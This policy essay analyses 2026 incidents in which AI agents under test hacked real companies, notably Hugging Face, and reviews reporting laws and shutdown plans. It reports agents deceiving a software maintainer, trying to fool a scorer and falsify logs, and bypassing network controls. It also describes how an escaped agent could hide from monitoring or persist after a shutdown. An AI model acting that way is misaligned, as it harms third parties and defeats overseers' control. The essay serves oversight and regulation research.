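Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. Meta's test was connected to the internet by accident, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. Much less is public about why those models acted as they did.

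The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately gave agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July. In ten of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI judged the deception a by-product of pursuing the task and was unsure how far the agent believed its targets were real.

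### How strong is the evidence for loss of control?

Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that the attack was a publicity stunt to advertise powerful products, which the law firm Pinsent Masons noted some commentators suspected. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a columnist who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied.

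A better objection is that these were ordinary security failures. Khlaaf points out that test environments of this kind are notoriously insecure. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in Scientific American that people were lumping together quite different failures, and that all of them involved a lack of monitoring. The test conditions were also unusual, because the developers had told the models to hack, removed their filters and, in many cases, set them tasks with no legitimate solution. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended, and that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

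The research literature partly supports the sceptics. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined 19 studies of eight properties that might lead an AI system to escape human control. Three of the researchers independently rated whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered the whole property, and had results that would carry over to real use. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

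| Property | Judgement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Several demonstrations, but under artificial prompts |
| Reward hacking | Weakly plausible | Two studies agree, but the behaviour was rare |
| Agency, learning the wrong goal, persuasion, self-preservation | Weakly plausible | Few studies or narrow experiments |
| Situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) | Weakly implausible | The soundest study found evidence against it |
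| Autonomous replication | Speculative | Two studies point in opposite directions |

No study scored well on whether its results would carry over to real use. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results, yet they still found the evidence weak. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI, so complacency is unlikely to explain the verdict.

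Uuk and colleagues used "weakly plausible" to grade the quality of the evidence, not to estimate a probability. They covered only models available up to mid-2025, a year before the attack on Hugging Face. They add that realistic evidence about the most dangerous properties may be impossible to get, because no responsible researcher would let a model make a real attempt to escape.

The incidents of 2026 accidentally provided some of that realism. They make reward hacking and deception considerably more plausible, since agents did both against real companies and people. The evidence on situational awareness is harder to interpret. Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation, so it may not have known that its surroundings were real. But when Anthropic replayed the incident with clearer signs that they were, the model continued its attack until the evidence was unambiguous.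 AISI likewise reported in October that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks.

The Hugging Face case offers little evidence of self-preservation, since some agents gave up their own chances for the sake of the group. METR and Anthropic both found models pursuing a test result, with no sign that they were seeking power or survival. The attack was also not a loss of control in the sense used here, because OpenAI could stop the runs once it knew about them. The sceptics therefore have a good case against reading the attack as the start of a machine rebellion. That case offers much less reassurance to the next victim, since an attack by an agent pursuing only a high score would be just as harmful.

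The "ordinary security failure" argument also leaves out the model's own behaviour. The attacker was the product under test rather than an outsider, and a stronger barrier would have denied it the opportunity without changing what it did when it found one. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, asked in Booth's article what to expect of much more powerful models if developers cannot contain this one. Even if the failure was ordinary, dangerous industries usually address such failures with binding security standards enforced by inspectors. Booth reported that, at the time of the attack, no law governed the security of models that developers run internally.

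## Incident-reporting laws in California, New York and the European Union

OpenAI admitted its role in the attack on Hugging Face eight days after the attack ended. Booth said that no law had compelled it to do so. That is probably true of American state law, but the European Union already had a reporting duty. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU required developers of general-purpose AI to report incidents in July 2025. California and New York have since passed their own laws. All these laws rest on the idea that a developer knows far more about its models than any government and may prefer not to disclose bad news.

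### Who must report, and to whom

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but the state can fine only the large ones for failing to do so.

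New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act, *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on substantial changes with the legislature, and signed the amendment in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the Act's main provisions with text very close to that of California's law and set the Act to take effect on 1 January 2027.

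The EU's AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). Only providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones, must report serious incidents. As enacted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the California and New York laws. Providers report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

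Much of the practical detail is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act. According to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code and Meta has not. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the Code's reporting deadlines, which range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

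| | California | New York, first version | New York, final version | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Anyone training a model above 10^26 operations | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | As in California | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| What they must report | Certain injuries, mass harm, or deception by a model that shows greater catastrophic risk | Mass harm, or certain failures that show an increased risk of it | As in California | Serious harm to people, property, infrastructure, rights or the environment |
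| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if life is in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney General and the state's emergency services division | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
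| In force in July 2026 | Yes | No, already replaced | No | Yes, but fines only from 2 August |

### The attack under California's four categories

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. One is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or removal, that results in death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt in the July attack, so this category does not apply, whatever files the agents reached. The injury requirement also means that if a thief stole a model and used it to take $900 million from banks, the developer would not have to report the theft under this category. SB 53's whistleblower protections use a wider definition, which also counts loss of property.

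Another category is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The agents carried out a cyberattack without oversight and arguably evaded control as well, but the harm was far too small to qualify. Even the $100 million of computing that Hugging Face's chief executive requested from OpenAI is only a tenth of the $1 billion threshold.

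Loss of control of a model is reportable if it causes death or bodily injury. The statute does not define loss of control, and lawyers could dispute whether agents that OpenAI could have switched off were out of control. The attack was not reportable under this provision either way, because it injured no one.

The remaining category covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The developer must report this if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied this wording to the attack in July, when the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR later found that many agents wanted to fool an automated scorer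 and that some tried to falsify their records.

OpenAI could still argue that the agents did not subvert monitoring, since the scorer did not exist. The existing controls were network restrictions, which the agents bypassed by exploiting software flaws. California's Attorney General could reply that a falsified record deceives anyone who later reads it, including OpenAI's staff. The exception for evaluations probably would not help the company, since ExploitGym tests whether a model can exploit a specified flaw and gives it no reason to attack a third party.

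Arnold and Llerena expect the last condition, increased catastrophic risk, to be the hardest to meet. They argue that almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the potential for catastrophe, and that an incident with limited losses and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. The opposing case is also reasonable, because the statute's own list of catastrophic conduct includes unsupervised cyberattacks and evading control. On balance, a careful lawyer could have advised OpenAI that it did not have to report. The larger defect is that the developer must decide whether an incident shows catastrophic risk before anyone outside the company has seen the evidence.

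Under the state laws, a single injury is enough to make an incident reportable if someone has tampered with the weights or the developer has lost control of the model, and the deception category requires no actual harm. Booth's summary, that the laws apply "only if an incident risks causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries" or over $1 billion in damage, is therefore too simple. Booth is right that the bar is very high, though, and these thresholds still affect the deception category indirectly, through the definition of catastrophic risk.

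### New York's first version and its replacement

The final RAISE Act repeats California's four categories almost word for word, so the same doubt applies to it. The Act was also not yet in force when the attack happened, which neither Booth's article nor Arnold and Llerena's analysis mentions.

Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored the Act, wrote after the attack that the legislature's original version would have required disclosure. He is probably right, though OpenAI could have contested this. That version defined a safety incident as a known case of "critical harm" (at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damages), or one of four lesser events that gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of such harm. These included a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request, and a critical failure of technical controls. The attack fits both descriptions,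 and neither requires showing deception. OpenAI would still have had to judge whether the attack was evidence of increased risk, but not whether the increase was "material".

Bores blames lobbying by OpenAI, Bloomberg and the investment firm a16z for the change. The revision also removed a ban on deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and cut the maximum fine for a repeat violation by 90%.

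The final version of New York's RAISE Act is stronger than California's law in two respects. One is that the reporting period can start sooner. Governor Hochul's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), mentioned only a deadline of 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident occurred. A company could have delayed that deadline by putting off the determination. Under the enacted text, the 72 hours can also start when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) correctly treats this as a difference from California's law.

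New York's new office can also make rules, and may consider requiring further information if that would help safety and transparency. In California, a department can only recommend that the legislature update certain definitions, such as "frontier model". New York's rulemaking power might let the office ask for reports of less serious events, but a court could decide that regulators cannot widen a reporting trigger that the legislature deliberately narrowed.

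### Reportable in Europe, partly by luck

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) says that the attack was reportable under EU law and that OpenAI reported it to the AI Office. The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), includes an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to serious harm to property. It sets no minimum number of casualties or amount of financial damage. Running code on a company's servers and copying its private repositories can plausibly count as serious harm. The definition also covers breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and the agents' use of other people's leaked credentials might qualify as a breach of data-protection law.

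"Serious" is still vague. DLA Piper notes that many of the definition's terms have no clear meaning in the Act, and Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* lists the criteria for reporting among the questions the Code of Practice leaves open. A company that wanted to avoid reporting could say that Hugging Face had repaired the damage within days, but it would take some risk in doing so. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, so an honest company loses little by reporting a doubtful case.

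The Act might not apply at all to the next attack of this kind, because it exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. Most of the agents in the July attack ran on an unreleased prototype, but some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling. If every agent had used the prototype, OpenAI would have had a much better argument that the Act did not apply, even though Hugging Face would have suffered the same damage.

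The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, found lawmakers and lawyers unsure what happens when a model escapes from a test meant to be contained. The Commission told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market and that it would examine each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued that the Act cannot become a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. Uuk's reading is more sensible, because the exemption is easier to justify when a test affects only the company running it. Until the Commission or a court adopts his reading, a developer can act as if the exemption still applies after a model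 escapes.

Even then, a second gap would remain, because an incident counts only if it leads to one of the listed harms. If Hugging Face had shut the agents out before they did any damage, the Act's definition would not have required a report, although the agents' behaviour would have been just as informative.

### What the AI Office can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had powers over providers that Christoph describes as an escalating sequence. It can require a company to hand over technical documents and other information. If that is not enough, or if its panel of independent scientists raises an alarm, it can evaluate the model, appoint outside experts and demand access, including to source code. It can then require the company to reduce a risk or, in the most extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The company may instead offer commitments, which the Commission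 can make legally binding.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* and Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) both list restriction, withdrawal and recall among the office's powers. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the firm William Fry, told MLex that the office cannot restrict models from the European market and that its powers end at fines. He is wrong about restriction, but the office has no way to shut off a model itself, so if a company refuses to withdraw one, the practical consequence is a fine. Christoph estimates that a fine of 3 per cent of turnover could exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. California's maximum fine is $1 million.

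The Commission prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and use formal powers only if those fail. MLex reported in September that the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act was to send information requests to more than 30 AI companies. The Next Web counted 36 people in the unit responsible. Christoph cites a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 staff supervising these models by 2030. Under an earlier EU law on large online platforms, the Commission opened its first proceedings within months, though none led to a fine in the first year. Christoph notes that the Commission had a larger staff for that work.

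### High thresholds or near misses

California deliberately chose a high threshold. Its governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 describes the new law as taking a "very light-touch approach". Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* presents this approach as a way to build up evidence for later regulation without halting the development of a useful technology.

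There are also practical reasons to be cautious about requiring reports of every incident, because AI models frequently misbehave in tests. An OpenAI employee told Booth that incidents related to the July attack had been "happening for a while", and the day before its admission OpenAI disclosed that it had shut down a different internal model after it left its test environment. In April, Anthropic said that it had learned of unauthorised access by one of its models when the model emailed a researcher. If every such event had to be reported within three days, a small state office could receive so many reports that it overlooked the alarming ones. Companies would also have a reason to monitor less if they had to report everything their monitoring detected.

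Aviation history supports the other side of the argument. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines. The US government then created the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports of near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but didn't. NASA runs the system so that pilots do not have to confess to the agency that licenses them, and it removes names from the reports. The licensing agency generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports within ten days.

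OpenAI had a near miss on 4 July, a week before the attack, when agents crashed an internal service they had taken over. Neither SB 53 nor the EU definition clearly required OpenAI to report it. If laws require reports only after mass harm, officials will mostly receive reports of events they have already seen on the news. Under a near-miss rule with New York's 72-hour deadline, a report would have been due around 7 July, the day OpenAI resumed its tests and four days before agents entered Hugging Face's servers.

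Arnold and Llerena suggest several ways to limit the burden of reporting. A company could send a brief notice during an emergency and a full account afterwards. It could report less urgent events periodically, in combined and anonymous form. They would also set minimum standards for risk assessments, so that a company cannot avoid a reporting duty by not looking for risks. Their proposed triggers include unexpected information, signs of advanced ability in areas such as biology and hacking, and security failures. "Unexpected" seems too vague for a legal duty, because a company can always claim that it expected the problem. A better rule would require a report whenever an agent leaves its test environment or takes over a system it was not given, since logs can show whether that happened.

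The comparison with aviation is limited because pilots report voluntarily and as individuals, whereas AI incident reports come from companies with secrets to protect. A detailed account of an escape could also help an attacker. SB 53 does let individual employees responsible for managing safety incidents go to the Attorney General or federal authorities without retaliation. But they must have reasonable cause to believe that there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. An engineer who saw the agents' message board in June might not have been confident of either.

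Reports also need to describe the human decisions behind an incident. California requires a mechanism that collects the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, objects that the deception category covers only the model and not whoever prompted, deployed or configured it. Some of the most useful facts about the July attack concerned what OpenAI's staff had done. They had switched off filters, set tasks that no model had solved, and restarted the tests after a serious warning. A company could omit all of this from its short and plain statement and still comply.

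### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

No US federal law specifically required OpenAI or Anthropic to report their agents' break-ins. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, instead investigated under a general power. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had opened an inquiry that summer into possible consumer-protection violations and sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

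The FTC can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries. A company that tells customers its testing is secure while its staff know otherwise could be engaging in deception, however few people the failure hurts. The FTC therefore does not have to show that a casualty threshold was met, and it can subpoena internal messages that would never appear in a report to California.

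The same breadth makes the power an unreliable substitute for a reporting duty. The FTC can't ask about an incident until it hears of it, and even then it can choose not to ask. Its legal theory also fits some victims better than others. Hugging Face, for example, was attacked by a product under test rather than misled by an advertisement. A company that has made few safety promises may also have less to fear from a deception case.

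### What officials could do with a report

These laws set clearer reporting triggers and give officials more information than the company policies they supplement. They attach a deadline and a penalty to defined events, though the American definitions miss too much. They also give officials some sources besides the developer's incident report. Anyone can file a report in California, and in New York once its law takes effect. Large developers must send both states summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default. In the EU, the AI Office can inspect a model directly. None of these sources is fully independent of the developer, since the companies write the summaries and Hugging Face could not have named the responsible model when it disclosed the attack.

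The laws fail to provide the power to act in time. The attack ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not discover its agents' role until 20 July. Had they applied, California's law would have required a report by 4 August and New York's by 23 July. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger would not have helped, because it covers only critical safety incidents that threaten death or serious physical injury.

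Regulators would have struggled to intervene even if they had received a report earlier. California's Office of Emergency Services can review a report and pass it to the governor, the legislature or federal agencies, but SB 53 gives it no power to order a company to stop a test. If it had received a near-miss report on 7 July, it could have asked OpenAI to keep its tests switched off, but OpenAI could have declined. New York's office will be in much the same position. The EU's AI Office can demand changes, but its process of requests, dialogue and evaluation is poorly suited to an attack that lasts a weekend, and recalling a prototype has little effect when no customer has it. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that such intermittent oversight does not equip regulators to intervene in what agents are doing.

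## Plans for responding when an AI system is out of control

Even if a regulator learned of an AI attack within minutes, someone would still have to stop it. The developer can stop an agent that runs on the developer's own servers. Once the agent runs on other people's machines, the developer may have no way to stop it, however carefully the model was trained and tested.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University report on US shutdown powers, describes a hypothetical case. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, trains it further for commercial hacking work and runs it as an agent on rented space in a shared data centre. The licence gives the developer no control over the running agent. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and creates new accounts for itself under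 the firm's name. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It also gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

Colgan and colleagues list six steps that people could take against an agent, in order of escalation:

| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor the agent | Developer, deployer | The agent hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
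| Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its credentials | Developer, cloud company | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer does not control |
| Shut down the data centre | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers and exchanges, data-centre operator | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
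| Cut off the electricity | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

From the fourth step on, the developer has no role. Police might also have to seize equipment, emergency agencies would have to keep hospitals running, and a foreign government would have to deal with any copy of the system in its territory. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) point out in *AI Kill Switches* that whoever orders a shutdown must first find out where the incident originates, what measure would stop it with the least disruption, and who controls that measure. A response plan therefore needs an up-to-date list of whom to call.

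### RAND's proposals

In a July 2025 report for RAND, Somani and colleagues found that governments and companies had no common framework for responding to a loss of control over an AI system. Companies' safety policies differed on when to escalate a problem, and there was no clear threshold for treating a loss of control as an emergency. The report proposes measures for detection, escalation and containment.

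To improve detection, governments and developers would agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for recognising it. Researchers would make tests for dangerous behaviour more reliable, and governments would share information and track computing resources. For escalation, developers would write down who must be told what, and rehearse the procedure regularly. Governments would consider mandatory incident reports, which California and New York have since required by law. They would also give developers' employees a protected way to raise concerns, as California now does. For containment, developers would prepare fast, flexible measures. Firewalls and malware scanners remain essential but may not be enough, and stronger measures could also fail if a system gains control of substantial resources before anyone notices.

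In Brown's example, rehearsals at the developer would achieve little because the developer cannot see the agent. Tracking computing resources might help officials find the rented machines. The proposals also leave others to decide when an incident becomes an emergency, which is the hardest question.

### Warning levels and degrees of control

One answer is to copy intelligence agencies, which list the signs that would precede an attack and then watch for them. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), applies this method to AI with seven indicators. A system may deceive people, scheme (pursue its own goals covertly while appearing to comply), or manipulate vulnerable users. It may resist shutdown or correction, acquire unauthorised access, or competently pursue the wrong goal, like the coin-collecting agent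 described earlier. The seventh is drift, a gradual loss of good behaviour during use. IST has already found examples of all seven in experiments or real use. It combines the indicators into five warning levels above a baseline of zero.

| Level | Main signs |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | None in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies finding the same sign |
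| 3, high | Consistent incidents across different uses, or two or more indicators in one system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, deliberate concealment, measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, correction ineffective, harm at scale |

Apollo Research's *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) instead classifies incidents by their outcome. It reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of them concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. It distinguishes three degrees. A "deviation" does limited harm, is fairly easy to contain, and does not count as loss of control. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would.

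The boundary between a deviation and bounded loss of control is $1.4 billion of damage. Stix and colleagues took it from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted the figure for inflation. They plot scenarios by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). Both scores come from the same formula:

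score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

A score of 100 corresponds to $550 trillion, and the $1.4 billion boundary scores 62. Both of the chart's scores come from the same estimate of damage, so it really has only one dimension. It cannot show an agent that does little damage but is almost impossible to remove.

A third classification, from Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), sorts incidents by the response they require. An incident is Class 0 if people can contain it without disrupting more than one data centre. Class 1 incidents require significant restrictions on infrastructure such as networks and data centres, and Class 2 incidents require a widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure.

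Suppose the agent in the Brown example costs its victims $600 million, and technicians need three weeks to remove it. IST's scale could place this incident at Level 2, 3 or 4. The agent shows at least three of the scale's indicators (deception, scheming and unauthorised access), conceals itself and does measurable harm, which seems to fit Level 4. But the description of Level 4 also mentions widespread incidents, and it is unclear whether every item must be present. If every item must be, the incident is Level 3, because one system shows several indicators, or even Level 2, because it is isolated.

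The incident scores about 60 on Apollo's scale, just below the boundary for loss of control, so it counts as a deviation. But Apollo describes deviations as easy to contain, which does not fit this incident well. Under Gruetzemacher's classification, it is Class 0 if the agent runs in a single data centre, but probably Class 1 if it has spread copies more widely. It would also meet RAND's definition of loss of control, since human oversight failed and hospitals were at risk.

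The three classifications disagree about intermediate cases, where officials would most need a common threshold, but agree much better on extreme ones. A model that lies only in a laboratory test is at IST's Level 1 and would not count as an emergency under either of the others. An agent that disabled a continent's power grid for a month would be at or near the top of IST's scale, clearly a bounded loss of control under Apollo's classification, and at least Class 1 under Gruetzemacher's.

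The three differ partly because one measures warning signs, another the damage, and the third the response required. A government could reasonably use all three. Warning signs appear first, so they should be enough to start an investigation. Officials will rarely know the damage until later, but they need some estimate of it to justify closing a network.

### Containment and its costs

The right response also depends on whether the AI system is working against the people trying to stop it. Gruetzemacher calls an incident adversarial if it is, and accidental if control fails for other reasons, such as many automated systems reacting to one another too fast for people to intervene.

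| Class | Adversarial incident | Accidental incident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI systems against it | Automatic kill switches, isolated test environments, points where a person must approve |
| 1 | Splitting or shutting down networks, denying it computers, international action | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting national networks, emergency control of computing |
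| 2 | Shutting down power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting cross-border links |

The measures for accidents work like the circuit breakers that halt US stock trading after a steep fall. They act automatically, break the chain of reactions and allow a quick restart. If the breaker fails, it should leave the systems disconnected. Against an adversary, officials would escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they were sure it had worked. But they would have to know early which kind of incident they faced, and Gruetzemacher leaves detection to future work. The false logs in the Brown example suggest an adversary, but they could also come from an agent that had merely learned that accurate logs lead to its work being interrupted.

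The strongest measures could do more harm than the AI system. A network outage lasting days could disrupt supply chains, and a long power cut would threaten people on life support. Gruetzemacher expects Class 2 measures to disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. Under his rule, officials should use a measure only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the measure would cause, so a $600 million fraud would not justify blacking out a region.

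A deliberate blackout might not even stop the agent. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Officials could therefore cut power to a whole town without stopping the agent.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three last resorts against an AI system that has spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI. One such AI would hunt down and delete the rogue system, and another would multiply quickly and compete with it for computing power. Gruetzemacher notes that an AI built to hunt the rogue system would probably need as much freedom as its target, which would mean releasing a second hard-to-control system.

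Containment also does not remove the threat, because an adversarial system could hide copies of its weights on consumer devices, ready to run again when the networks come back. Operators would need to find those copies or replace the equipment, and restart their systems in a restricted "safe mode". The longer this takes, the more damage containment does. Reserves of food and medicine would reduce that damage and make leaders more willing to act in a real emergency.

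### Who could lawfully give the order

Under current US law, no federal or state official could quickly cut the power to an escaped AI system, according to Colgan and colleagues. The fastest lawful route is for a private company, such as the data-centre operator, to act voluntarily. If it refuses, officials would realistically have to go to court, which takes time.

A bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would change this by letting the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down models that endanger human life or the economy (Rozen, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, 2026). Developers of the most powerful systems would also have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or stop them (Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). The bill had not passed by late November, when Lieu hoped to get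 it through before the new Congress took office (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House*, 2026). In the Brown example, the requirement to keep this technical ability might force the developer to keep a remote off switch for models it licenses, but that would not stop copies the agent had made elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues object more generally that current proposals focus on who decides to stop a system and neglect how to stop it.

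Britain has no such power either. *Preparing for AI Emergencies* (Whittaker) quotes a 2025 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, which found that the government lacks "the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". An official register of AI risks includes loss-of-control scenarios, Jarvis told Parliament in February (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Yet the government rejected calls for a kill switch in September, according to Hale (*You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, 2026). The EU's AI Office can order a company to withdraw a model, but only through the slow process described earlier. China issued an official guide to emergency response for generative AI services in September 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

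Some critics fear that shutdown powers would be too easy to use. Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, warns that fear of AI catastrophe could make emergency powers normal before any emergency has happened. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) adds that the US proposals leave unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. These are good reasons to write a narrow law, with a defined trigger, a short time limit and prompt court review, but weaker reasons to have no law, because without one, officials facing a real emergency would probably stretch older powers not written for AI.

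Participants in the exercises described in RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* wanted governments to agree on escalation thresholds in advance. Countries would also need to cooperate, since a distributed system would rarely stay within one country's borders. Chatham House, a London research institute, recommends that international bodies draft commitments for particular kinds of crisis, so that governments do not have to wait for a comprehensive treaty or improvise their entire response.

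### What public sources can and cannot detect

All these plans depend on someone noticing the problem. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) investigated whether people outside governments and AI companies could do so using open-source intelligence, meaning information anyone can lawfully collect. They interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, nuclear non-proliferation and AI safety, and identified 12 kinds of trace an uncontrolled system might leave.

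The most promising evidence that an AI system is out of control is ordinary users' conversations with AI systems, which people often post online. Researchers can search these posts for deception or disobedience, and one British project has already collected hundreds of incidents this way. The interviewees also considered it suspicious when an agent does far more than its task requires, or uses methods as sophisticated as a state's for a trivial purpose. Constant activity at inhuman speed is weak evidence because it is easy to imitate.

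Copies of an agent spreading across the internet would be much stronger evidence, but Bollinger and colleagues rate the chance of detecting them from public sources as low unless regulators provide access to private data. They are more hopeful about detecting traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models, since an agent that depends on such a model must keep contacting it. They list this among the methods that need no privileged access, which seems optimistic because they also say that the cloud companies are the ones who can see the relevant traces. An agent running entirely on its own hardware would not produce this traffic.

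Bollinger and colleagues conclude that public sources alone cannot detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Such sources are better at revealing slow changes, such as an AI system inside an institution gradually exceeding its role. In the Brown example, a public hospital's spending records might eventually show the false consulting fees. The records would then help investigators, but too late to stop the payments. The methods were untested when the paper appeared in June 2026, a few weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

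### Could a capable system outpace the plan?

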